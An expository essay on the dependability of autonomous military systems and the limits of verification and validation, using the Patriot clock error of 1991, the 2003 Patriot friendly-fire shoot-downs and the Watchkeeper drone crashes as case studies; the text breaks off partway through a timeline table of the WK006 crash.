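# Dependability of Autonomous Military Systems and the Limits of Verification and Validation

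## The five attributes of dependability and what V&V checks

Dependability, a term from computer engineering, is the ability of a system to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Autonomous military systems act without continuous human control. For example, a drone flies a patrol route by itself, an uncrewed boat keeps clear of other ships, and an air-defence battery picks out incoming missiles faster than its crew could. The people who field such systems therefore need grounds for trusting them in advance, and many of those grounds come from verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks whether a system has the properties listed in its specification, and validation checks whether that specification describes what is needed.

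Verification and validation normally happen before fielding, and both check the system as it is at that time. Many military systems then change. Engineers update the software, settings have to change when the enemy brings new equipment, and some systems can learn while they operate. Whether the earlier checks can still justify trust in the changed system depends partly on what "trust" covers.

### Two definitions

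Engineers have worked on a common vocabulary for dependability since 1980, when two professional computing bodies set up a joint committee on terms. The best-known result is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), whose definitions are meant to fit anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with its human operators.

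Avižienis and colleagues define a system's service as its behaviour as its users perceive it, where a user can be a person or another machine. The service is correct when it does what the system is for, and a failure is an event in which the service departs from that. A failure occurs either because the system does not comply with its specification or because it complies with a specification that is wrong. A drone that photographs every road on its list has still failed if the list left out the road that mattered. Verification against the list would not detect this failure. Validation might, though Avižienis and colleagues note that people sometimes recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

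The definition at the head of this section is the older of two and emphasizes justification, so a system that has never failed but that nobody has examined does not meet it. The second definition makes dependability the ability "to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable". It was added because real systems fail, and evaluators need a criterion for when a system that fails occasionally is no longer dependable. Under this definition, a single crash is a service failure, but a dependability failure occurs only when crashes exceed the agreed frequency or severity. People therefore have to agree on an acceptable level for stated classes of faults and a stated environment of use. For a weapon, the environment is the difficult part to specify because an opponent is working to change it.

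Avižienis and colleagues divide dependability into five attributes:

- Availability: the system is ready to give correct service when someone calls on it.
- Reliability: once correct service has begun, it goes on without a break.
- Safety: the system has no catastrophic consequences for its users or its surroundings.
- Integrity: nobody and nothing alters the system in an improper way.
- Maintainability: the system lends itself to repair and to other changes.

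Security combines two of these attributes, availability and integrity, with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. In a security context, "improper" alteration means unauthorised alteration, and availability counts only for authorised actions. A drone that flies every patrol while the enemy watches its video feed could have all five attributes but would still lack confidentiality.

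### A patrol drone in numbers

Take a drone that patrols a border in flights of 10 hours. The figures are illustrative and describe no real aircraft. It operates for 50 hours on average between failures, and a repair takes 5 hours on average. Its availability is the share of time in which it is ready to fly:

A = 50 / (50 + 5) = 0.91

Its reliability is the probability that it gets through a given period without a failure. With a constant failure rate of one per 50 hours, that probability falls exponentially with the length of the mission:

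R(10) = exp(−10/50) = 0.82

If the drone were ordered to fly at 100 arbitrary moments, it would be ready about 91 times and would complete its patrol about 74 times (0.909 × 0.819 ≈ 0.74).

Availability and reliability can change independently. If the repair time falls to half an hour, availability rises to 0.99 while reliability stays at 0.82. A table in *De la sûreté de fonctionnement à la résilience* (Laprie, 2008) applies the same arithmetic to a system that runs for 100 hours between failures, which is available 99.01% of the time if restoring it takes an hour and 99.98% if it takes a minute. Reliability can also fall while availability stays the same, which is worse for a patrol. A drone that failed every 5 hours and took half an hour to repair would match the first drone's availability of 0.91 but complete only 14% of its 10-hour flights.

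The constant failure rate is a common assumption. Trinh, Cürüklü and Ekström of Mälardalen University also model the time to failure with an exponential distribution. The assumption suits parts that break at random, but it suits software less well because a program tends to fail on particular inputs, and how often it receives them depends on where the drone flies. A fault that appears only over snow causes no failures in summer. The figure of 50 hours is an average over an operational profile, meaning the conditions a system meets in use and how often it meets each of them. If the drone moves to another front, the average may no longer hold, even if the software is unchanged.

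Neither number measures safety. The 50-hour figure counts every failure equally, from a dead radio to a crash into a village. If one failure in a hundred is a fatal crash, there is one fatal crash per 5,000 flight hours, or four a year for a force that flies 20,000 hours a year. If the share were one in ten, there would be forty a year, with the same availability and reliability. The definition of safety also needs interpretation for a military system, because an armed drone is meant to harm certain targets. The specification has to state what counts as a catastrophic consequence. Harm to friendly troops and bystanders presumably does, and perhaps an incursion across the border does too.

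For the same drone, integrity would mean that its software, maps and list of forbidden zones are the ones that the responsible people approved. The 2004 definition covers tampering, damage, and actions that prevent a correct upgrade of information, so an enemy who stops a new list of forbidden zones from reaching the drone has harmed its integrity even if its stored files are unchanged. A technician can check those files against approved copies, but a match shows only that the files are intact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes this limit for agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. According to the paper, an item in an agent's memory can be intact and still wrong, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.

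The example's mean repair time of 5 hours measures only part of maintainability. Maintainability also covers modifications, such as fitting a new camera or loading software that recognises a new type of vehicle. The mean repair time does not show how long these changes take, how much checking they need, or whether the crew can go back to the old version if the new one malfunctions.

Availability is measured as a share of time, reliability as a probability over a mission, safety as a rate of rare events, integrity by comparison with an approved state, and maintainability as an amount of work. If these were combined in a weighted sum, a good score for availability could hide a bad one for fatal crashes. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus yet on how to measure dependability and security, and left the matter for later work.

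The attributes can also conflict, and the first conflicting pair that Avižienis and colleagues name is availability and safety. Suppose the designers add a rule that the drone must land whenever two of its sensors disagree, and that this happens once in 25 flight hours, mostly for harmless reasons. Patrols would then end early three times in 50 hours instead of once, and the chance of completing a 10-hour flight would drop from 0.82 to 0.55. Availability would also fall, because somebody must fetch and inspect the aircraft each time. The rule may still be right if it prevents enough crashes. Wang and colleagues conclude that each attribute needs its own measure, since stopping can preserve safety but prevent completion of the task. In a military setting, stopping may not even be safe, because soldiers who rely on the drone's warning may die if it lands.

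### From fault to failure

V&V looks for the causes of failures. "Fault", "error" and "failure" have distinct meanings here, though people use them interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, and it may lead to a failure, which is a departure from correct service.

Suppose the drone's software reads ground height from the wrong map sheet along the seam between two sheets. This fault stays dormant until a route crosses a seam. It then becomes active and causes an error, a ground height in memory that is 40 metres too low. If the drone is flying high, the next reading overwrites the wrong value and nothing happens. If it is descending, it may hit a hillside, which is a failure. For the infantry company that relied on the patrol, the missing drone is a fault in the company's own larger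 system, where it can cause further errors and failures.

Some faults are external, such as an enemy's attempt to send the drone false commands. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. An example is a receiver that accepts commands without checking who sent them.

Two features of the chain make testing hard. First, most development faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that engineers struggle to reproduce. The seam between map sheets is a mild case because it stays in one place. Second, a long time can pass between a fault and the failure it causes. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems made up of several language-model agents. The fault entered at a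 median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure. These percentages should not be applied to drones, because the agents answered questions and wrote software rather than flying patrols, and a language model did the annotation. They do show that an error can remain in an autonomous system for a long time before anyone sees a failure.

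### Four means, and where V&V belongs

Avižienis and colleagues group the means of achieving dependability into four kinds. Fault prevention keeps faults out, for instance through design rules and programming languages that exclude certain mistakes. Fault tolerance keeps the remaining faults from causing failures, as when a drone compares two altimeters and ignores the faulty one. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are present, how many will appear and what they are likely to do. Prevention and tolerance enable a system to deliver trustworthy service, while removal and forecasting give people reasons to believe that it can.

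V&V is part of fault removal. Before a system is fielded, fault removal consists of verification, diagnosis and correction. If verification shows that the system lacks a required property, engineers diagnose and correct the fault, then verify again because the correction can introduce a new fault. Fault removal also includes validation, which checks the specification itself. Engineers can do some verification without running the system, by inspecting the code, proving theorems about it, or searching a model of its possible states for bad ones. The rest requires running the system, mostly to test it. Testing every possible input is generally impractical. Testers must also be able to tell a right output from a wrong one, which engineers call the oracle problem. For a drone that has to choose which of several movements to follow, people may disagree about which output is right.

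A test flight can serve fault removal or fault forecasting, and the two are easy to confuse. Engineers looking for faults choose routes and weather likely to cause trouble, so five hundred hours of these flights give little indication of how often the drone will fail on an ordinary patrol. To estimate its failure rate, they can fly the mix of conditions it will meet in service. The 2004 taxonomy classifies this operational testing as forecasting. In five hundred hours of it, however, the drone may never cross a seam between map sheets, and estimating the rate of rare failures takes a very large number of hours.

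How much of the problem V&V can address also depends on what causes failures. *Dependability and its Threats*, a 2004 slide set by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, breaks down the failures caused by non-malicious faults. In ordinary computer systems, such as back-end servers, it attributes about 60% of them to development faults. In larger controlled systems, such as commercial aircraft, that share was 15 to 20%, and human interaction with the system, such as operators' mistakes, was the largest cause, at 40 to 50%. The slides add that those mistakes often originate in development. The figures are rough and more than twenty years old, but they suggest that checking a military system means checking it together with the people who run it.

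Even careful analysis is not enough to show that a system deserves trust, and Avižienis and colleagues gave three reasons. Knowing whether the test conditions match reality requires a mastery of the technology and its future use that is rarely achievable. Some attributes, such as safety with respect to accidental faults in development, had no accepted basis for calculating probabilities. The specification that everyone checks against probably contains faults too. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) reports a related view on software from a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee held that where high dependability is required, testing alone does not provide sufficient evidence and must be combined with evidence from analysis. It also held that certification should rest on a dependability case, which consists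 of a claim, its evidence and the argument that connects them.

The first of the three reasons applies most strongly in war. A civil engineer can collect years of weather records for a site, but a force testing a drone in peacetime has to guess at an enemy's jammers, decoys and tactics, some of which do not exist yet.

### A system that changes is under development

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues splits a system's life into two phases. Development runs until the system has passed its acceptance tests, and use begins when it enters service. Design faults can arise in both phases, because systems are modified during use. Avižienis and colleagues count all such modifications as maintenance, along with repairs, and write that maintenance "is a development process". Whatever can go wrong while engineers build a system can go wrong again while they modify it, and the modification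 can add hazards of its own, such as a wrong setting entered during a change on a running system.

A drone whose software changes every month is therefore under development and in service at the same time. Its acceptance tests covered the first version. Suppose the estimate of 50 hours between failures came from ten failures in 500 flight hours. Those data apply to the version that was flown. An updated version has no flight hours, so the force can use the old estimate only by assuming that the two versions are similar enough.

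Deciding how much of the old evidence still applies takes judgement, and reliability engineers have begun to write rules for it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a change of software or policy as a repair, like replacing a mechanical part. It calls for measured results for the exact configuration in use, a record of every change, and a retest of whatever parts each change affects, because evidence can expire when the model, its data or its tools change. The paper proposes this method without testing it, and the method depends on knowing which parts a change affects. That is often feasible in a program made of separate modules, but harder in a neural network, where retraining to recognise one new vehicle can shift the response to others.

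A system's behaviour can change after fielding in two ways. In the first, engineers write a new version, test it as far as time allows and load it onto the drones. Each version has a number and a date, the whole fleet can run the same one, and somebody decides to release it. The release decision is a natural point for V&V, even if the deadline is short. In the second, the system learns on board during operation and alters its own stored parameters. There may be no release and no date, and two drones that were identical when they left the factory diverge, so hours flown by one become weaker evidence about the other.

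A drone that flies around a storm is doing neither, because only its inputs have changed, not its rules. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner cite a related distinction from earlier work on self-adaptive software, in which adaptation is open if the system can take in new behaviours while it runs and closed if it cannot. A drone that switches between three sets of flight settings, all known before fielding, adapts in the closed sense, and engineers can test all three. With open adaptation, they cannot test in advance the behaviours that the system will acquire later.

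Onboard learning does not fit the 2004 taxonomy well. Under the broad definition it is maintenance, because it modifies the system during use. But the same paper distinguishes maintenance from fault tolerance by the involvement of an external agent, such as a repairman, test equipment or a remote reload of software, and a drone that retrains itself in flight has none. Pan and colleagues in effect propose restoring the external agent. They would treat each change that the system makes to itself and keeps as a repair, give it a version number and requalify the system. They also call for independent verification, with human confirmation of consequential changes. This would subject learning to the same discipline as updates, but it would also remove some of the speed that makes onboard learning attractive, especially for a drone that has lost contact with its base.

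### Dependability that persists

Laprie, who co-wrote the taxonomy, proposed the term "resilience" to address change in a short conference paper, *From Dependability to Resilience* (2008). The security researcher Dacier quotes its definition as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes", or more briefly, dependability that persists through change.

In his slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie sorted the changes by nature (functional, environmental or technological), by timing (from seconds to years) and by how foreseeable they were. A planned new version is foreseen, while a new type of threat may be unforeseen. His examples of slow changes included the reorganisation that comes with a military coalition. He concluded that systems need verification during operation as well as before deployment. One idea, still in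 preparation at the time, was to copy a running system from a snapshot and test the copy in the place of deployment without disturbing the original. In his French slides of 2008, he went further and asserted, without proof, that predicting behaviour before deployment is out of reach when changes never stop and many parts interact. He was referring to vast networks of computers. A drone swarm that shares data and gets new software every week is closer to those systems than a single drone with a yearly update, which is a much easier case.

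Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, raised the suspicion that "resilience" was a new label for what engineers already studied as fault tolerance and dependability. He accepted that it was new to count change itself among the disturbances a system must withstand, because existing methods worked reasonably well for fairly closed and stable systems, and many systems no longer fit that description. This view seems fair. A system can meet the older definition on the day of acceptance, but a claim of resilience applies to a whole series of versions, so supporting it requires stating which changes it covers and collecting evidence after each one.

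*How Resilient is your computer system?* calls a system resilient when changes do not invalidate its dependability mechanisms, a narrower formulation that an engineer could check. Suppose the patrol drone has a collision warning that looks 300 metres ahead, and an update raises the drone's speed from 20 to 40 metres per second. The warning still works as specified, but it now leaves 7.5 seconds for a turn instead of 15. A test of the new flight software alone could miss this. A warning that adjusted itself would solve this problem, but Strigini cautions that a defence flexible enough to meet new conditions may also behave in ways its designers did not foresee.

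## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system went through a change much like the patrol drone's jump from 20 to 40 metres per second. Engineers designed it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. A Patriot battery has a ground radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers, and its computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects. Patriot is still the Army's main air-defence system, and *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that 18 countries operate the system.

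The Patriot system failed in opposite ways in two wars. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### A clock that ran slow

The main account of the Dhahran failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO staff interviewed the engineers who maintained the software and checked the Army's explanation against the program code.

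When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be at the next detection. The radar then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited region around that point. If the object turns up inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and on the time since the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

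The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact finite form, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value was cut short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992, worked backwards from GAO's figures and concluded that the computer kept 23 digits after the binary point:

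stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.099999905

error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's figures show how far this moved the range gate. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the last column is scaled up from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after 8 hours.

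| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the gate has shifted by 50%, the Scud is at its edge and the system no longer tracks it. The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still leave the Scud far outside the gate.

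Skeel noticed a puzzle in this explanation. The prediction uses the interval between two radar detections, so how long the computer has been running should not matter. If both clock readings are too low by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. Over a one-second interval, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimetres.

According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because of a wartime software change. Programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, leaving the whole 0.34 seconds in the result. Skeel does not name his source, and GAO attributes the error to the short registers without mentioning a partial change. But his account explains why total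 running time mattered, which GAO's does not. If he is right, the inaccuracy had been harmless for years until an update in the field made it dangerous.

### Fifteen days to deliver a fix

The designers had expected a battery to operate at one site for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the batteries guarded airfields, ports and cities from fixed positions. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that most crews still shut their computers down briefly after several hours, which reset the clock to zero and hid the fault. Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

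Patriots had no built-in data recorder. US commanders had decided against attaching external recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders attached them. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received a warning from Israel, which had found a 20% shift after 8 hours. The office's engineers confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

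Officials did not use the Israeli data to calculate when the system would stop working, although simple arithmetic shows that a 20% shift in 8 hours means a 50% shift in 20 hours. They assumed that no American crew ran a battery for that long. On 21 February the program office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming, but it did not specify how long was too long. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (Seattle Times, 1991) quoted a program office report saying that staff had attached no significance to the change because they had not seen tracking problems of this kind before. Stars and Stripes reported that operators received no alert. GAO's account of the message is probably more reliable because it is later and rests on interviews and documents.

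The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Engineers had prepared it in 5 days, but delivery took another 10, which Army officials attributed to arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Installation would have taken one or two hours. Maintainability, measured as the time from the Israeli report to a working fix at Dhahran, was therefore 15 days.

Meanwhile, the crew could have remedied the problem without new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock to zero. A restart every 8 hours would have taken at most about 0.3% of the battery's time (90 seconds in 28,800). The crew only needed to know how many hours the system could run before a restart.

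The arithmetic for the patrol drone assumed a constant failure rate, which does not fit the Patriot. Its ability to track a Scud declined with every hour since the last restart, and after about 20 hours this fault alone was enough to prevent tracking. An average over all batteries would have hidden the decline, because most of them restarted often. Alpha Battery was switched on and manned throughout, but for about the last 80 hours it was not available in the sense of being ready to give correct service against a Scud, and the crew had no indication of this.

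A correct clock would not have guaranteed an interception. The project manager claimed that Patriot had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two of his main documents did not support the figure. Nobody has established how likely Patriot would have been to protect the soldiers at Dhahran if its clock had been correct.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

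Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The following history of the automatic mode comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shoot-downs. Patriot's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in 1991, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for step-by-step human control.

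A battery uses identification friend or foe (IFF) to tell friendly aircraft from enemies. It sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft returns a coded answer. In 2003 coalition aircraft used several kinds of code, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4.

On 22 March 2003 a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on the screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system queried the track and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which identified a long list of contributory factors:

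- The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were very broad. A Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought that the Army should have based them on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit did not show certain failures of that kind. Procedures existed for aircraft with a broken IFF, but the crew had to know that it was broken.
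- The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace.
- Training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

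The board uses "autonomous" to mean that this battery was cut off from headquarters. People still decided whether to fire. The board put the time they had to decide at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters because the board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command traced the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence.

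Eleven days later, on 2 April, an F/A-18 was returning from central Iraq to its aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's findings that two Patriot batteries and the command centre above them all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and that each report made the operators more confident in the others. They were probably overconfident, because batteries of the same design can make the same mistake. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

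Central Command's summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley attributes it to radar interference, which produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a target and found the F/A-18.

Hawley also gives a different account of the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Investigators also disagreed about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated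 standard launch procedures, whereas Hawley holds that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he has a position to defend.

### Ready to fire and safe to friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's performance in its main task, missile defence, "a substantial success" in 2003. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The system's operating protocol was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. The board considered this the right design for heavy missile attacks.

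Enemy missile attacks were light, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, about 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. That is one per 20,500 sorties, but 18% of the 11 engagements by US batteries. When real targets are so rare, even a low rate of misidentification can make a large share of engagements mistaken.

The best firing criteria for a system like Patriot depend on the mix of enemy missiles and friendly aircraft it faces. As a hypothetical example, suppose stricter criteria would halve the number of friendly aircraft shot down but let through one enemy missile in ten. In the conditions of 2003, the change would have saved about one aircraft and let through about one missile. In an attack by 200 missiles with few friendly aircraft nearby, it would let through 20 missiles and save almost no aircraft. Engineers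 who tune the criteria for one of these situations make the system worse in the other, so someone has to reconsider the criteria when conditions change.

In 2003, commanders changed how Patriot units operated twice within two weeks. They first put the launchers on standby, trading some readiness for safety, but according to Hawley this also created the ambiguity that led to the death of the F/A-18's pilot. The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. In Hawley's words, the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

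Some improvements avoid this trade-off. Criteria fitted to Iraq's actual missiles would have excluded more friendly aircraft without missing more enemy weapons, provided the intelligence was right. A working transponder, loaded codes and a data link to headquarters also give the crew better information, so they can hold fire on friends without responding more slowly to enemies. The Defense Science Board asked for better identification, better sharing of the air picture and more operator control, though more operator control may slow the response to a heavy attack.

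### What testing found, and what it could have found

The simplest explanation for the failure at Dhahran is that nobody had tested the system for 100 hours because nobody had planned to run it that long. In a two-hour trial the gate would have shifted by about 14 metres, or 5%, which testers could easily have overlooked. The system would have correctly passed verification against a requirement to run for a few hours at one site. That requirement became wrong once the batteries moved into fixed positions, and validation is meant to find such errors. The Army ran an endurance test after the war, but it could have run one in the autumn of 1990, after the deployment began and before the fighting started.

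If Skeel's account is right, verification could also have caught the problem. A reviewer who listed every place where the program converted clock time, and checked each for the new routine, would have found the omission without running the system. The Army changed the software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, which makes the omission easier to understand but does not excuse it.

Most of the faults of 2003 had already appeared in tests or training exercises. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing with the same complaint about electronic identification in general. Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the magazine that tests had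 found communications problems in identifying friend or foe as far back as the early 1990s. Hawley reports that Patriot had misclassified tracks in repeated operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and crews were not trained to account for it. In these cases V&V detected the faults, but the organisation did not make the corrections that should have followed.

According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the system's known classification errors but never tested whether they could. Testers treated the soldiers' performance as secondary and relied mostly on questionnaires to assess it. The crews were also poorly prepared to catch errors. According to the briefing described by Government Executive, Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's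 board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". A trial with ordinary crews, many friendly aircraft and a few false tracks would have tested the Army's assumption.

Such a trial would not have needed to reproduce a shoot-down. If every sortie carried the same risk of one shoot-down per 20,500 sorties, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of producing one. Misclassified tracks are presumably much more common, and testers can insert them deliberately and watch how the crew responds. Testers could also have run recordings of friendly aircraft coming in to land through the classification software, which might have exposed the overly broad missile criteria. An analysis of how the Tornado's IFF could fail should have revealed that some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The head of RAF Strike Command afterwards recommended a cockpit warning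 for every failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

The Army had not prepared for some other conditions. The Patriot was built to meet massed attacks and was poorly suited to a battery operating without its communications equipment in airspace with thousands of friendly flights. The practice of leaving launchers on standby in automatic mode was at most eleven days old when it failed. It involved no software change, so a rule requiring retesting after each software update would not have covered it. An hour in a simulator might have shown what would happen when the crew was ordered to make the launchers ready.

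In 2006, the Army tested new software, written partly in response to the shoot-downs, with a crewed unit. Hawley's team observed the test, in which simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly left out the crews' difficulties. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to its firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, but Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

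## The crashes of the British Watchkeeper drone

The crew of a Watchkeeper, the British Army's surveillance drone, has less direct control than a Patriot crew, which can stop a launch. The Watchkeeper crew sends commands by data link from a cabin on the ground, and only the onboard computer moves the control surfaces. Five Watchkeepers crashed in Britain between 2014 and 2018. In the first two crashes, the computer registered a landing while the aircraft was still in the air and then pushed the nose down.

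### An aircraft that lands itself

Thales UK won the contract to develop Watchkeeper in 2005 and based it on the Hermes 450, a drone made by the Israeli company Elbit. It is unarmed, weighs up to 500 kilograms, has a wingspan of almost 11 metres and carries cameras and a radar. The fullest public account of how the drone lands is *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an inquiry by the Defence Safety Authority, which investigates British military accidents.

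The aircraft had the usual clearances. In September 2013 the Military Aviation Authority confirmed that the design was airworthy, and on 28 February 2014 the Army received an initial release to service, which permits military crews to fly a type. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) explains that Thales flew its own tests from West Wales Airport under separate permits. Strict software certification had helped to delay the programme by years, and the flight software was rated at the second-highest of four safety integrity levels. However, the aircraft's documents set no formal cloud or visibility limits for landing.

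An automatic landing begins at the Connect Point, the last waypoint of the route home. The computer switches on two laser altimeters there and steers the aircraft onto a glide path of 3 degrees. At 7 metres the aircraft starts to level off. At 1 metre the computer opens a short "ground touch" window in which it can register a touchdown. Once it has registered one and checked for a bounce, it sets its state to "on ground" and moves the tail surfaces to press the nose wheel onto the runway so that the wheel can steer.

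The Hermes 450 detected touchdown with a mechanical switch on the main landing gear. Some of these switches had failed, and they were more likely to break on the rough strips that Watchkeeper also had to use. Thales therefore replaced the switch with software that looks for an upward jolt combined with a dropping nose. A switch on the nose wheel remains, but it only keeps the radar and laser from operating on the ground, and the landing software does not use it.

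If a measurement goes out of limits during the approach, the computer aborts the landing and the aircraft climbs away. The crew can switch off some of these checks with eleven individual overrides, or all of them with a master override, which leaves only the crew's abort button working. If the master override is on and there is an altimeter fault, the ground touch window opens at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in the GPS height.

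### Two false landings

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was landing Watchkeeper WK031 at West Wales Airport. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, the official report found that the system wrongly registered a landing on final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground. The Defence Safety Authority adds that the false touchdown occurred within a window that opened at 20 metres. The window opens that high only when the master override is on, so the crew must have selected the override.

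The second crash happened on 2 November 2015, when an Army crew was bringing WK006 back to Boscombe Down after a training flight. The cloud base was below 100 feet (30 metres) and visibility was 200 metres. The ground radar that normally guides the landing had broken down, so the aircraft used GPS.

At the Connect Point, about 110 metres up, the laser altimeters gave heights of less than a metre because their light bounced off cloud just beneath the aircraft. Their manufacturer puts their effective range at 1 to 50 metres, so they were unlikely to measure the height correctly from there even without cloud. The computer did not compare their readings with the height from GPS or air pressure, and it opened the ground touch window.

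This happened on all three approaches. On the first, the computer registered no touchdown. On the second, it registered a touchdown and a bounce. Both times a time limit saved the aircraft, because the computer aborts the landing if no landing roll has begun within 2.8 seconds of the first valid reading. The crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". The time limit had no override of its own, so the crew selected the master override, which was the only way to prevent another abort.

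| Time | Height | Event on the third approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15:49:46.0 | 110 m | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 m, and the ground touch window opens |
| 15:49:47.2 | about 100–110 m | The computer registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
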